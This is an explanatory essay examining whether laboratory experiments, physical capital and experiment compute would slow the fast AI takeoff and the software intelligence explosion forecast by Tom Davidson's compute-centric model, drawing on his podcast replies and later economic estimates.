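# Do experiments and physical capital limit Tom Davidson's fast AI takeoff?

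## How Davidson's model represents experiments and capital

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. A short takeoff would leave governments and developers little time to notice danger signs or to test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimated a median takeoff length of about three years.

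Davidson's model already includes limits from experiments and physical capital, and how much they slow progress depends on how the model works. The standing objection to a fast takeoff is that progress needs experiments, machines and factories as well as thought. A laboratory with a million artificial researchers would still have to wait for its tests to run and for builders to finish the next chip plant.

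### Effective compute and the gap

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. For a plumber, that includes diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. "Readily" means that firms would profit from handing the task to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone now doing the task. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

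Both milestones concern what AI could do. Davidson calls this kind of takeoff "capabilities takeoff" and distinguishes it from "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's actual effects. Capabilities takeoff would be over even if a shortage of factories delayed full use of such AI for decades.

The model tracks progress by effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run of the day (the computation that produces a new AI system), the formula is:

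effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. If researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with half the operations, the software term doubles, which has the same effect as buying twice as many chips.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. The evidence is thin, and he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The improvement from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a gap of about 100,000 times, while the relation between brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggests about 100 times.

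By a simple estimate, human investment alone would be enough to cross the gap in around eight years. Laboratories can at first devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. Once that share stops growing, they depend on bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year.

### The loop and its results

The Full Takeoff Model, the growth model that produces the forecasts, adds the work that AI does along the way. At each step, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in algorithm research, chip research and the wider economy. Better algorithms, better chips and a richer economy make the next run larger, so AI can do more tasks. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about five years in the full model, compared with about 12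 years without AI's help.

The research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff in the simulations is 2.9 years. It is shorter than five years partly because the sampled gaps tend to be smaller than 10,000, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own values.

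| Percentile | Simulations: whole economy | Simulations: AI software and chip research | Davidson's own view: whole economy | Davidson's own view: AI software and chip research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The simulated figures cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the same website, gives a median of 3.6 years, but the difference is small compared with the spread of the results. Davidson adjusted the simulated figures by eye to get his own percentiles. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mainly because AI ability might jump suddenly. Otherwise he lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in putting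 AI to work, moving people to new tasks and gathering data.

### What partial automation is worth

The strength of the loop depends on how far plentiful AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on others. Davidson represents this with a CES production function, a formula for output from two or more inputs in which the ease of replacing one by another stays constant (CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For two inputs K and L it reads:

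Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, a is the weight on K, and ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, each input depends more on the other. Once ρ drops below zero, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, leaving only the K term, so output approaches a ceiling that only more K can raise.

The same logic applies to a long list of tasks. Suppose AI takes over a share x of them, and the people who did those tasks move to the rest. Each remaining task now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labour as before. If the work done on AI's tasks grows by the same factor, so does total output. If AI does unlimited work on its tasks, their terms drop out of the formula and only the human tasks limit output, which rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x) to the power 1 + 1/(−ρ).

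Davidson's best guess for ρ in this calculation is −0.5, which makes the power 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. For 20% of tasks the range is 1.25 to 1.95, and for 75% it is 4 to 64. "Output" can mean GDP or the amount of research done in a year.

The upper figure for half the tasks depends heavily on ρ. It would drop from 8 to 4 at ρ = −1 and rise to 32 at ρ = −0.25. Davidson chose −0.5 based on evidence he describes as only weakly relevant, so the value for AI research in particular remained an open empirical question.

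### Where capital and experiments come in

The calculation so far includes only people and AI. The Full Takeoff Model also includes physical capital, meaning machines and equipment, which does a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. The model has separate CES functions for goods and services, chip research, and software research. In software research, experiment compute takes the place of physical capital. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limited stock of chips can limit progress no matter how many researchers there are.

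Because capital has its own tasks, even an unlimited supply of AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional) could increase GDP and speed up research only so far. Davidson's "wild guess" is that automating all cognitive work with unlimited AGIs, but adding no capital, would multiply GDP by about 6 and the pace of chip research by about 100. The longer text, *Takeoff speeds report*, puts the GDP figure nearer 4 in a footnote. It also gives the example of a house, which needs certain physical inputs however much thought goes into building it. On these assumptions, going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two.

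The CES formula shows how the two ceilings can lie so far apart. If K and L both start at 1 and L then grows without limit, output tends to a^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.5, a weight of 40% on capital gives a ceiling of about 6, and a weight of 10% gives 100. (These weights are illustrations and not the model's own settings.)

Davidson explained to a reader why he made GDP more constrained than research, using a thought experiment in which the smartest human minds are copied into computers and billions of them run at 100 times normal speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research a great deal but, with technology held fixed, could not increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much. This intuition does not settle whether the right figure for research is 100, 30 or 10.

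An unnamed reviewer observed in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Davidson also represents a shortage of robots, in effect, by giving capital a larger share of tasks, and asked him to tell readers this earlier. The reviewer also wanted the sensitivity analysis to cover the importance of computational experiments, but expected them to limit progress less than they might, because researchers can often estimate how a new design will perform at full scale from runs that use a hundredth of the computation or less. These small runs need not use more computation as the largest runs grow.

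Each ceiling is the most that unlimited thought could achieve with the machines that exist at one moment. In the model, the stock of capital grows each year, and it grows faster once GDP grows faster, so both ceilings rise over time.

### Why the median depends little on the ceilings

Takeoff ends when AI can do the last cognitive task. The figures of 6 and 100 apply once that has happened and AI labour is unlimited. During takeoff, the tighter limit is usually the tasks that AI cannot yet do. A shortage of chips to run AI on is seldom the problem, because on Davidson's best guesses the world could run about 10 trillion copies of the first AGI by the time a laboratory trains it.

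Under the formula for partial automation, unlimited AI labour speeds up chip research 100 times only when AI has taken over about 78% of tasks. Until then, incomplete automation alone keeps the speed-up below the ceiling set by capital. GDP would reach its lower ceiling sooner, when AI has taken over about 45% of tasks, but GDP affects takeoff only indirectly, through the money available for chips and training runs.

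In footnotes that Open Philanthropy published with the report, Davidson uses a toy model to estimate how much AI speeds up progress. With help from AI, progress runs at a speed of 1/u, where u is the fraction of progress still to be made and falls from 1 to 0. Takeoff begins at u = 0.8. Without help from AI, the speed stays at 1 and the remaining progress takes 0.8 units of time. With help, it takes 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster and closely matches the full simulations.

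If experiments or machines cap progress in the toy model at 5 times the human pace, takeoff lasts 0.34 units, only 6% longer than without the cap, because the cap takes effect near the end, when little time remains. A cap at twice the human pace stretches takeoff to 0.445 units, which is 39% longer and would turn a takeoff of three years into one of a little over four. If AI gave no help at all, takeoff would take 2.5 times as long, or about 12 years in the full model's best-guess case. That is the longest takeoff a bottleneck can produce if it only cancels AI's contribution. To get a longer one from the same gap, a critic would also have to argue that human investment will achieve less than Davidson expects.

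Davidson's own test of the inputs points the same way. He moved each one from a cautious to an aggressive value, with the others held still, and ranked the seven that mattered most:

1. the effective compute needed to train AGI
2. the size of the gap
3. how much research gains from more people working in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
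6. how far cognitive tasks that AI cannot yet do hold research back
7. how far longer thinking by a finished AI can replace a bigger training run

The capital ceiling is not on the list, and the bottleneck in sixth place comes from human work. The ranking reflects only the range of values that Davidson considered reasonable, so it doesn't address the view that experiments restrict research far more than his cautious setting allows.

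### What the model leaves out

Davidson assumes that AI is put to work as soon as it can do the job. He acknowledges that this makes the economic forecasts too fast. In the median simulation, world output is doubling every 0.7 years by the last year before full automation. He expects the error to be smaller in AI research and chip-making, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. The reviewer argued that growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the delay between an invention and its use shrinks towards zero, so any fixed minimum delay rules out such growth.

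The model includes a delay between chip research and the production of better chips, because manufacturers may need to upgrade their plants or build new ones. It also caps the share of world output that goes to AI. A reader commenting on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* expected a rapid build-up of new kinds of robots to make previously plentiful parts temporarily scarce, but the model doesn't include new shortages of this kind. A later growth model, *GATE* (2025), partly addresses this with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing power or other capital quickly.

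Davidson's model also leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise, counting only algorithms and computation as inputs to AI. Takeoff is slower if these are slow to produce, but may be faster if AI can produce them quickly. The model omits AI's effect on research in other fields too. Including that effect would weaken the objection, because better materials, machines and building methods would let the economy get more from the capital it has.

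### Three claims that the objection can target

People who call takeoff "fast" may mean any of three things, and the shortage that matters differs for each.

One of Davidson's claims is that AI capability will grow quickly up to human level, and his three-year median is an estimate of how long this growth will take. In his model, experiments and capital slow this growth, but the cognitive tasks still left to people slow it more.

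Another is that a software intelligence explosion will follow, in which AI improving AI algorithms makes progress accelerate with no increase in hardware. In 2023 Davidson thought a temporary one was about 65% likely, and he expected superintelligence, AI far beyond humans at practically all cognitive tasks, within a year of AGI. In that scenario researchers are abundant and the stock of chips is fixed by definition, so experiment compute is the main suspected bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* counts this bottleneck among the strongest objections to such an explosion, but ultimately does not accept the objection.

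The remaining claim is that there will be an industrial explosion, in which the physical economy grows faster and faster as AI and robots build more robots and factories. The guess that GDP could rise only about sixfold without new capital is directly relevant to this claim. Once machines have replaced human labour, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from this point.

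## What Davidson answered on the 80,000 Hours podcast

Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Davidson about experiments and physical capital in episode #150 of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The three-hour episode came out on 5 May 2023. Experiments come up about half an hour in, during a discussion of explosive economic growth, and the two discuss the takeoff report only after the first hour.

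Rodriguez describes explosive growth as the world economy growing about ten times as fast as it has over the past century. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined it as growth of more than 30% a year. Davidson says on the podcast that tens of millions of people now work in research and development, and that soon after AGI, AI could do the work of billions of top researchers. If only a tenth of those AI researchers worked on technology, research effort would rise 10 to 100 times, and they might also think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Davidson expects about 100 times as many good new ideas each year, and technology that advances at least ten times as fast.

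Davidson himself then raises the objection that new technology takes experiments as well as ideas. Rodriguez gives the example of a drug trial that lasts five years. Davidson adds the examples of solar panels that need testing in different conditions and chemicals whose reactions nobody can predict.

His replies therefore defend rapid growth of the physical economy after AGI, which is closest to the industrial explosion claim. They assume a billion AI researchers, so they apply only after capabilities takeoff is over and don't directly support the three-year median. They also have little bearing on a software intelligence explosion, because AI research experiments run on chips rather than at laboratory benches.

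### Longer hours in the laboratory

Davidson guesses that researchers use a laboratory for about half the time they could. Rodriguez adds that laboratories could run 24 hours a day instead of eight, which would allow three times as many experiments. For research to go ten times as fast, each experiment would then have to yield about 3.3 times as much knowledge as it does now.

The two gains multiply to a factor of six only if the laboratory stands idle for half of its eight-hour day, and so runs for four hours in every 24. If Davidson means half of all the hours in a day, his figure already includes the nights. Full use would then only double the number of experiments, and researchers would have to learn five times as much from each one.

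The consultancy McKinsey estimates that biopharma companies use their equipment at about 35% efficiency, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. If that means the equipment runs for 35% of all hours, running it constantly would allow at most 2.9 times as many experiments. The actual gain would be smaller because instruments need cleaning, calibration and repair.

A robot in China provides a direct test of how much longer working hours speed up lab work. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm and hand that test water quality at the National Institute of Clean-and-Low-Carbon Energy. A skilled person completes 12 to 15 of these tests a day, and the robot completes 40 to 45. The robot moves at about human speed, so its advantage comes from working longer, and the threefold gain matches the increase in hours. But each test consists of about half an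 hour of continuous handling. A cell culture or a durability test already runs through the night, so night staff would speed it up less.

Laboratories can also run more experiments at once. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tests 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours. Parallel testing lets a laboratory run more tests in a 24-hour day, but it takes more equipment.

### Learning more from each experiment

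Davidson's main reply is that if AIs doing research could run only a few experiments, they would prepare each one with extreme care. They would work out which uncertainties matter most, spend months planning the details, and analyse the results from many angles. The planning need not cause much delay, because an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person can do 30 days of thinking in about seven hours.

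Planning can add only so much information. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit on average, and only when both results are equally likely. If researchers are already 90% sure of the result, they learn an average of 0.47 bits. Choosing a more uncertain question could roughly double that, but a larger gain would need a more detailed measurement or fewer botched tests.

Some evidence comes from self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many fewer experiments these laboratories need to reach a given goal, and found a median reduction of sixfold, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The median is well above the 3.3 in the example, but most of the studies compared the algorithm with random choice, which is a much weaker baseline than a good scientist.

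The few comparisons with people are less dramatic. In a simulated task where the only variable was the temperature of a chemical synthesis, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. Another study compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a problem with ten variables. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken their average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

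The reduction tended to be larger in problems with more variables, so a factor of 3.3 is plausible for some research. However, these algorithms only search among settings that people have specified. Davidson's AI researchers would also choose the question and develop the theory. That might help much more, but the benchmarks don't measure it.

A test with GPT-5 is closer to what Davidson has in mind. OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio had the model improve a standard protocol for molecular cloning, a way of copying pieces of DNA. Over several rounds, GPT-5 introduced a new mechanism and made the protocol 79 times as efficient. That figure measures the protocol's improvement, not how much faster the research went.

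### Workers and robots under AI direction

Davidson suggests keeping laboratories open all night by paying unskilled workers very high wages to follow instructions from AI. These workers would allow laboratories to run 24 hours a day instead of eight, so their contribution is already counted in the factor of three. His reply depends on whether good instructions can make up for a lack of laboratory skill.

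In the GPT-5 test, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), human scientists carried out the model's protocols and reported the results to it. AI direction worked in that test, but the people following it were trained scientists.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 untrained people eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible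 with no benefit.

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Novices in a cleanroom, a dust-free room for making tiny devices, wore headsets that let an AI system watch their work and guide each action. They reached an expert's level in a single session. Novices with only the equipment manual did not finish, or even start, in the time an expert took.

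The two studies differ in who directed the work. In the biology trial, novices had to work out what to ask and which materials to order, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. The cleanroom system gave people instructions as they worked, which is much closer to Davidson's proposal, though its task was narrower. The biology trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what later AI could do.

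Davidson expects robots to take over people's physical work in the longer run. He considers robotics "already very good" and doubts that a billion AI researchers would need long to design machines that can do this work. More than three years later, robots run many experiments without help, but mostly within narrow limits. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) says that self-driving laboratories still depend on controlled search spaces and that their ability to recover from faults is immature.

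Robots matter more to his case than night workers do because robots could also build more laboratories. Ten times as many laboratories could run ten times as many experiments, even if each laboratory operated for no more hours and produced no more knowledge than it does today. His answer about experiments then depends on how fast physical capital can grow.

### Trials on people

Davidson agrees that Rodriguez's example of a human trial is "particularly hard to speed up". He suggests that AI could learn how people think from the internet and long interviews. In the extreme case, he says, it could scan volunteers' brains and run experiments on digital copies of them at high speed.

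These ideas mostly concern psychology and how people would react to a new technology, and they do not solve the problem in the drug example. A digital copy of a brain has no liver or immune system, so it could not show whether a drug causes organ damage after four years. A simulation of the whole body might, but researchers would have to check it against real bodies before relying on it.

His other replies do not shorten such a trial either. Working around the clock doesn't help, because patients' bodies already respond to a drug day and night. Better planning could avoid failed trials and pick up early signs that a drug works, but measuring its effects after five years still takes five years. Suppose a new drug needs five years of laboratory work and then a five-year trial. If the laboratory work goes ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to five and a half, so the whole process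 is less than twice as fast.

This delay limits how soon each drug arrives, but not necessarily how many arrive each year. If researchers start ten times as many trials and can find enough volunteers, they will get ten times as many results each year after the initial wait. The delay slows progress more when each trial builds on the result of the previous one, because those trials cannot run at the same time. Many other technologies, such as solar panels and software, don't need long trials on people, so the example does not show that technology as a whole must advance as slowly as medicine.

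### Robots, factories and materials

Rodriguez next asks whether AI scientists would face the same limits as human ones. Davidson accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. He says the scientific workforce has grown by 4% or 5% a year for 80 years, which makes it about 23 to 50 times as large, while technological progress has slowed slightly if anything. But he answers that a workforce of AI and robots could grow much faster, perhaps doubling every year, and so more than offset the growing difficulty. This assumes the world can build chips and robots fast enough.

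Davidson told 80,000 Hours that small animals can double their numbers in a few months, and insects in days or weeks. He takes this to show that a "biological robot" can physically copy itself that fast. It is good evidence that no law of nature forbids rapid copying, but weak evidence about what engineers could build. An insect grows from food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot needs refined metals, motors and chips from long supply chains.

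Davidson said he had not seen a good analysis of how long a factory would take to build a copy of itself, but people he had asked guessed that it would take months.

Davidson says that if the world made as many tonnes of robots each year as it makes of cars, and each robot weighed 50 kilograms, it would produce around a billion robots a year. A billion such robots would weigh 50 million tonnes, as much as 50 million one-tonne cars or 33 million 1.5-tonne cars. Carmakers already build more cars than that each year, so his arithmetic holds. But weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make, because a plant that presses steel panels cannot switch to precision gears, sensors and robot hands without new equipment and suppliers.

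Davidson thinks material shortages are unlikely to matter early, because much of the Earth remains unmined and industries have long found substitutes for scarce materials. He can't rule out that some irreplaceable material would halt growth at, say, 100 billion robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would go from one billion to 100 billion in less than seven years.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, finding a substitute takes experiments, so the answer about materials relies on the answer about laboratories. Second, Davidson says that mining the Moon would hold little appeal in an economy used to doubling every year, because the investment might take ten years to pay off. The same reasoning applies to any mine or power station on Earth that takes years to build. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review published four months after the podcast with feedback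 from Davidson, still lists physical bottlenecks in production among the key open questions.

### How large the speed-up might be

Davidson is less confident about experiments in AI research itself. Near the end, Rodriguez asks what could make takeoff last more than ten years. Davidson describes a world in which AGI needs a huge amount of effective compute, chips have reached their physical limits, and companies already spend as much as they can. Only better algorithms could then drive progress. He concedes that algorithmic progress might slow too, because part of it may have recently come from the growing supply of chips for experiments.

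This concession applies to the growth of AI up to human level, and so to the three-year median. It qualifies his earlier estimate that research would "naively" go ten times as fast once AI does 90% of the tasks. That estimate assumes that only human labour is scarce, although the full model also includes experiment compute. The concession matters even more for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without new chips. Researchers and chips have both multiplied over the same years, so the rapid progress in that period is not enough alone to establish how much each contributed.

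Davidson also doesn't put a number on the gain in physical laboratories. He says that his measures would "go a long way to getting over the experimental bottleneck". The figures above allow a rough estimate. Running laboratories day and night gives a factor of about three. Choosing experiments better gives a factor of 1.3 when compared with a person on an easy problem, and up to six when compared mostly with random choice. Together they make research about 4 to 18 times as fast. Davidson's argument from plausibility is therefore consistent with the tenfold speed-up he expects, but it cannot show that the true figure is ten rather than four.

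## Evidence on whether computing experiments limit AI research

AI researchers usually test a new algorithm by training a model with it, often a small one, and comparing the result with what they had before. A software intelligence explosion depends on how far extra thought can make up for having only a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

### A ceiling borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that more thinking could not make up for a shortage of experiment compute for long. Among various kinds of software, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each increasing 3 to 4 times a year. This match suggests that experiments matter, but it does not show how well researchers could replace them.

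Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it looked at estimates from other parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. This means that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by only 0.7%. In the CES function, rho is 1 minus the inverse of this elasticity, so rho is about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a similar value in AI research would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

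Davidson answered in an April 2025 note for the research organisation Forethought, and began by turning rho into a speed limit. He applied the CES formula with experiment compute as K, cognitive labour as L and the pace of software progress as Y. With both inputs set to 1 today and equal weights of 0.5, the ceiling for a negative rho is:

maximum pace = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At a rho of −0.4 the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace, and at −0.2 it is 32 times. At zero the formula becomes the square root of K times L, which has no ceiling. The same formula gives the pace at intermediate amounts of labour:

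| Rho | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 times today's pace | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

A ceiling on speed does not by itself limit total progress. If software efficiency normally triples every year, a year at six times the normal pace would improve it about 700-fold. Epoch AI's figure of less than tenfold therefore requires a further assumption about how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson could not work out how Epoch AI reached that figure.

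### Whether today's balance is a fair starting point

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this calculation treats today's mix of researchers and chips as balanced. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Someone there could set both inputs to 1, choose −0.4 and conclude that no number of geniuses would make progress more than about six times as fast. Yet the real AI industry, with the same chips, already makes progress far faster than that one person could.

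Davidson replied that laboratories pay a lot for both top researchers and chips, so an extra unit of either cannot be nearly worthless. That supports giving the two inputs roughly balanced weights, but the ceiling depends heavily on the exact weights. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that each input's weight should match its share of spending if companies minimize costs. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the ceiling at −0.2 would be 7.6 instead of 32.

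Greenblatt also estimated that the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while the number of researchers grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If compute and researchers were strong complements, researchers should have become so scarce that extra chips were nearly useless, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Neither happened. Davidson found this persuasive and became more confident that rho is above −0.2, at least if the scarce input is compute itself.

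### Davidson's other replies

Studies of rho usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. A software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. This is an equally good reason to distrust −0.4 and any other value used in the same formula, including Davidson's.

The economic estimates also describe what happens when firms hire more workers, not when workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence. But if they are right, ordinary human talent would be enough to reach the ceiling at −0.4, and it is hard to believe that superintelligence would add almost nothing beyond that.

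Researchers could change their methods too. Estimates of rho tend to be higher over longer periods, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to work out how to use a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. They could look for improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around a finished model, and only one such approach would have to work.

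The comparison with long-run growth is imperfect because firms also buy new machines in the long run, while a software intelligence explosion involves no new chips. Any single route to improvement may also reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so it can improve by at most a factor of two.

Davidson's preferred range for rho, −0.2 to 0, comes from his judgement about the maximum pace of AI research, so it isn't independent evidence for that maximum. He asked AI researchers what they could do with abundant help. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code. He then judged a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, and worked out which values of rho fit.

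He argues that the exact value within this range matters little until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000 times. But in the table, it already matters at 1,000 times the labour, where the pace is 10 times today's at −0.2 and 32 times at zero. Full automation might bring that much labour almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

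Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defined one as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000 times in less than a year, without more hardware. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that is about ten and a half years of normal progress. It would be impossible if research could go at most six times as fast as it does now. If the substitution parameter between labour and compute is −0.2, it would take about 1,000 times today's labour. But some estimates of normal progress are as high as ten times a year, in which case an explosion would require only five years' worth of progress.

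### Experiments close to full size

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A software intelligence explosion would then increase both research labor and the number of experiments, which would raise the limit on research progress.

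Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are "near-frontier" ones, which use perhaps 1% as much computation as the largest training run. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so a small test can mislead. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of near-frontier experiments stays about the same even as algorithms improve, because developers use the improvements to train a more capable frontier model.

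Davidson answers that researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller experiments. He also notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. He argues that progress in algorithms would have slowed if these experiments were a bottleneck.

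The history is weaker evidence than it looks because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period, which may have made up for the shortage. There is also evidence that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Developers may have concentrated on methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips, so the gap may not be inevitable.

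### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research itself. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, and compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the price of compute relative to wages. Compute and labour are substitutes if companies respond to a 1% fall in that relative price by using over 1% more compute per employee, and complements if the increase is less than 1%.

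With total research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. This corresponds to a rho of about 0.6, so fixed compute would put no ceiling on what extra researchers could achieve. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

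The answers differ because each arithmetic operation became much cheaper, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. Companies bought far more operations per employee, and they kept paying for near-frontier experiments despite the rising cost.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, however much their price rises, so it could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.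 A constant error in this ratio would not change the elasticities, but a ratio that shifted over time or differed between companies would.

The wage data come partly from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

Even a firm estimate below 1 would not rule out every kind of explosion. Whitfill and Wu ask whether growth could accelerate without limit, which is very unlikely if the inputs are complements. Davidson's definition requires only one extraordinary year. With a rho of −0.2, the inputs are complements, but the ceiling of 32 still allows such a year.

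### Forecasts and the missing ceiling

In August 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden forecast how large a software intelligence explosion would be once AI had automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their model is of a standard type, and Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that models of this type measure all research effort in a single unit. Such models have no separate term for experiments that could cap progress.

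Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. But he counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, so the 49% figure doesn't account for any limit that experiments might impose.

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, describe the evidence on whether compute limits AI research as mixed. They write that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Their view is more cautious than Davidson's 2025 argument that the history of the past decade counts against a compute bottleneck.

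Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback already is. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported working four times as fast with AI, which is probably an overestimate. Even that speedup implies a gain of only about 9% per point since early 2025, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

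More chips would not remove every limit. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that twice as many researchers with twice the equipment may make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

### How well AI chooses experiments

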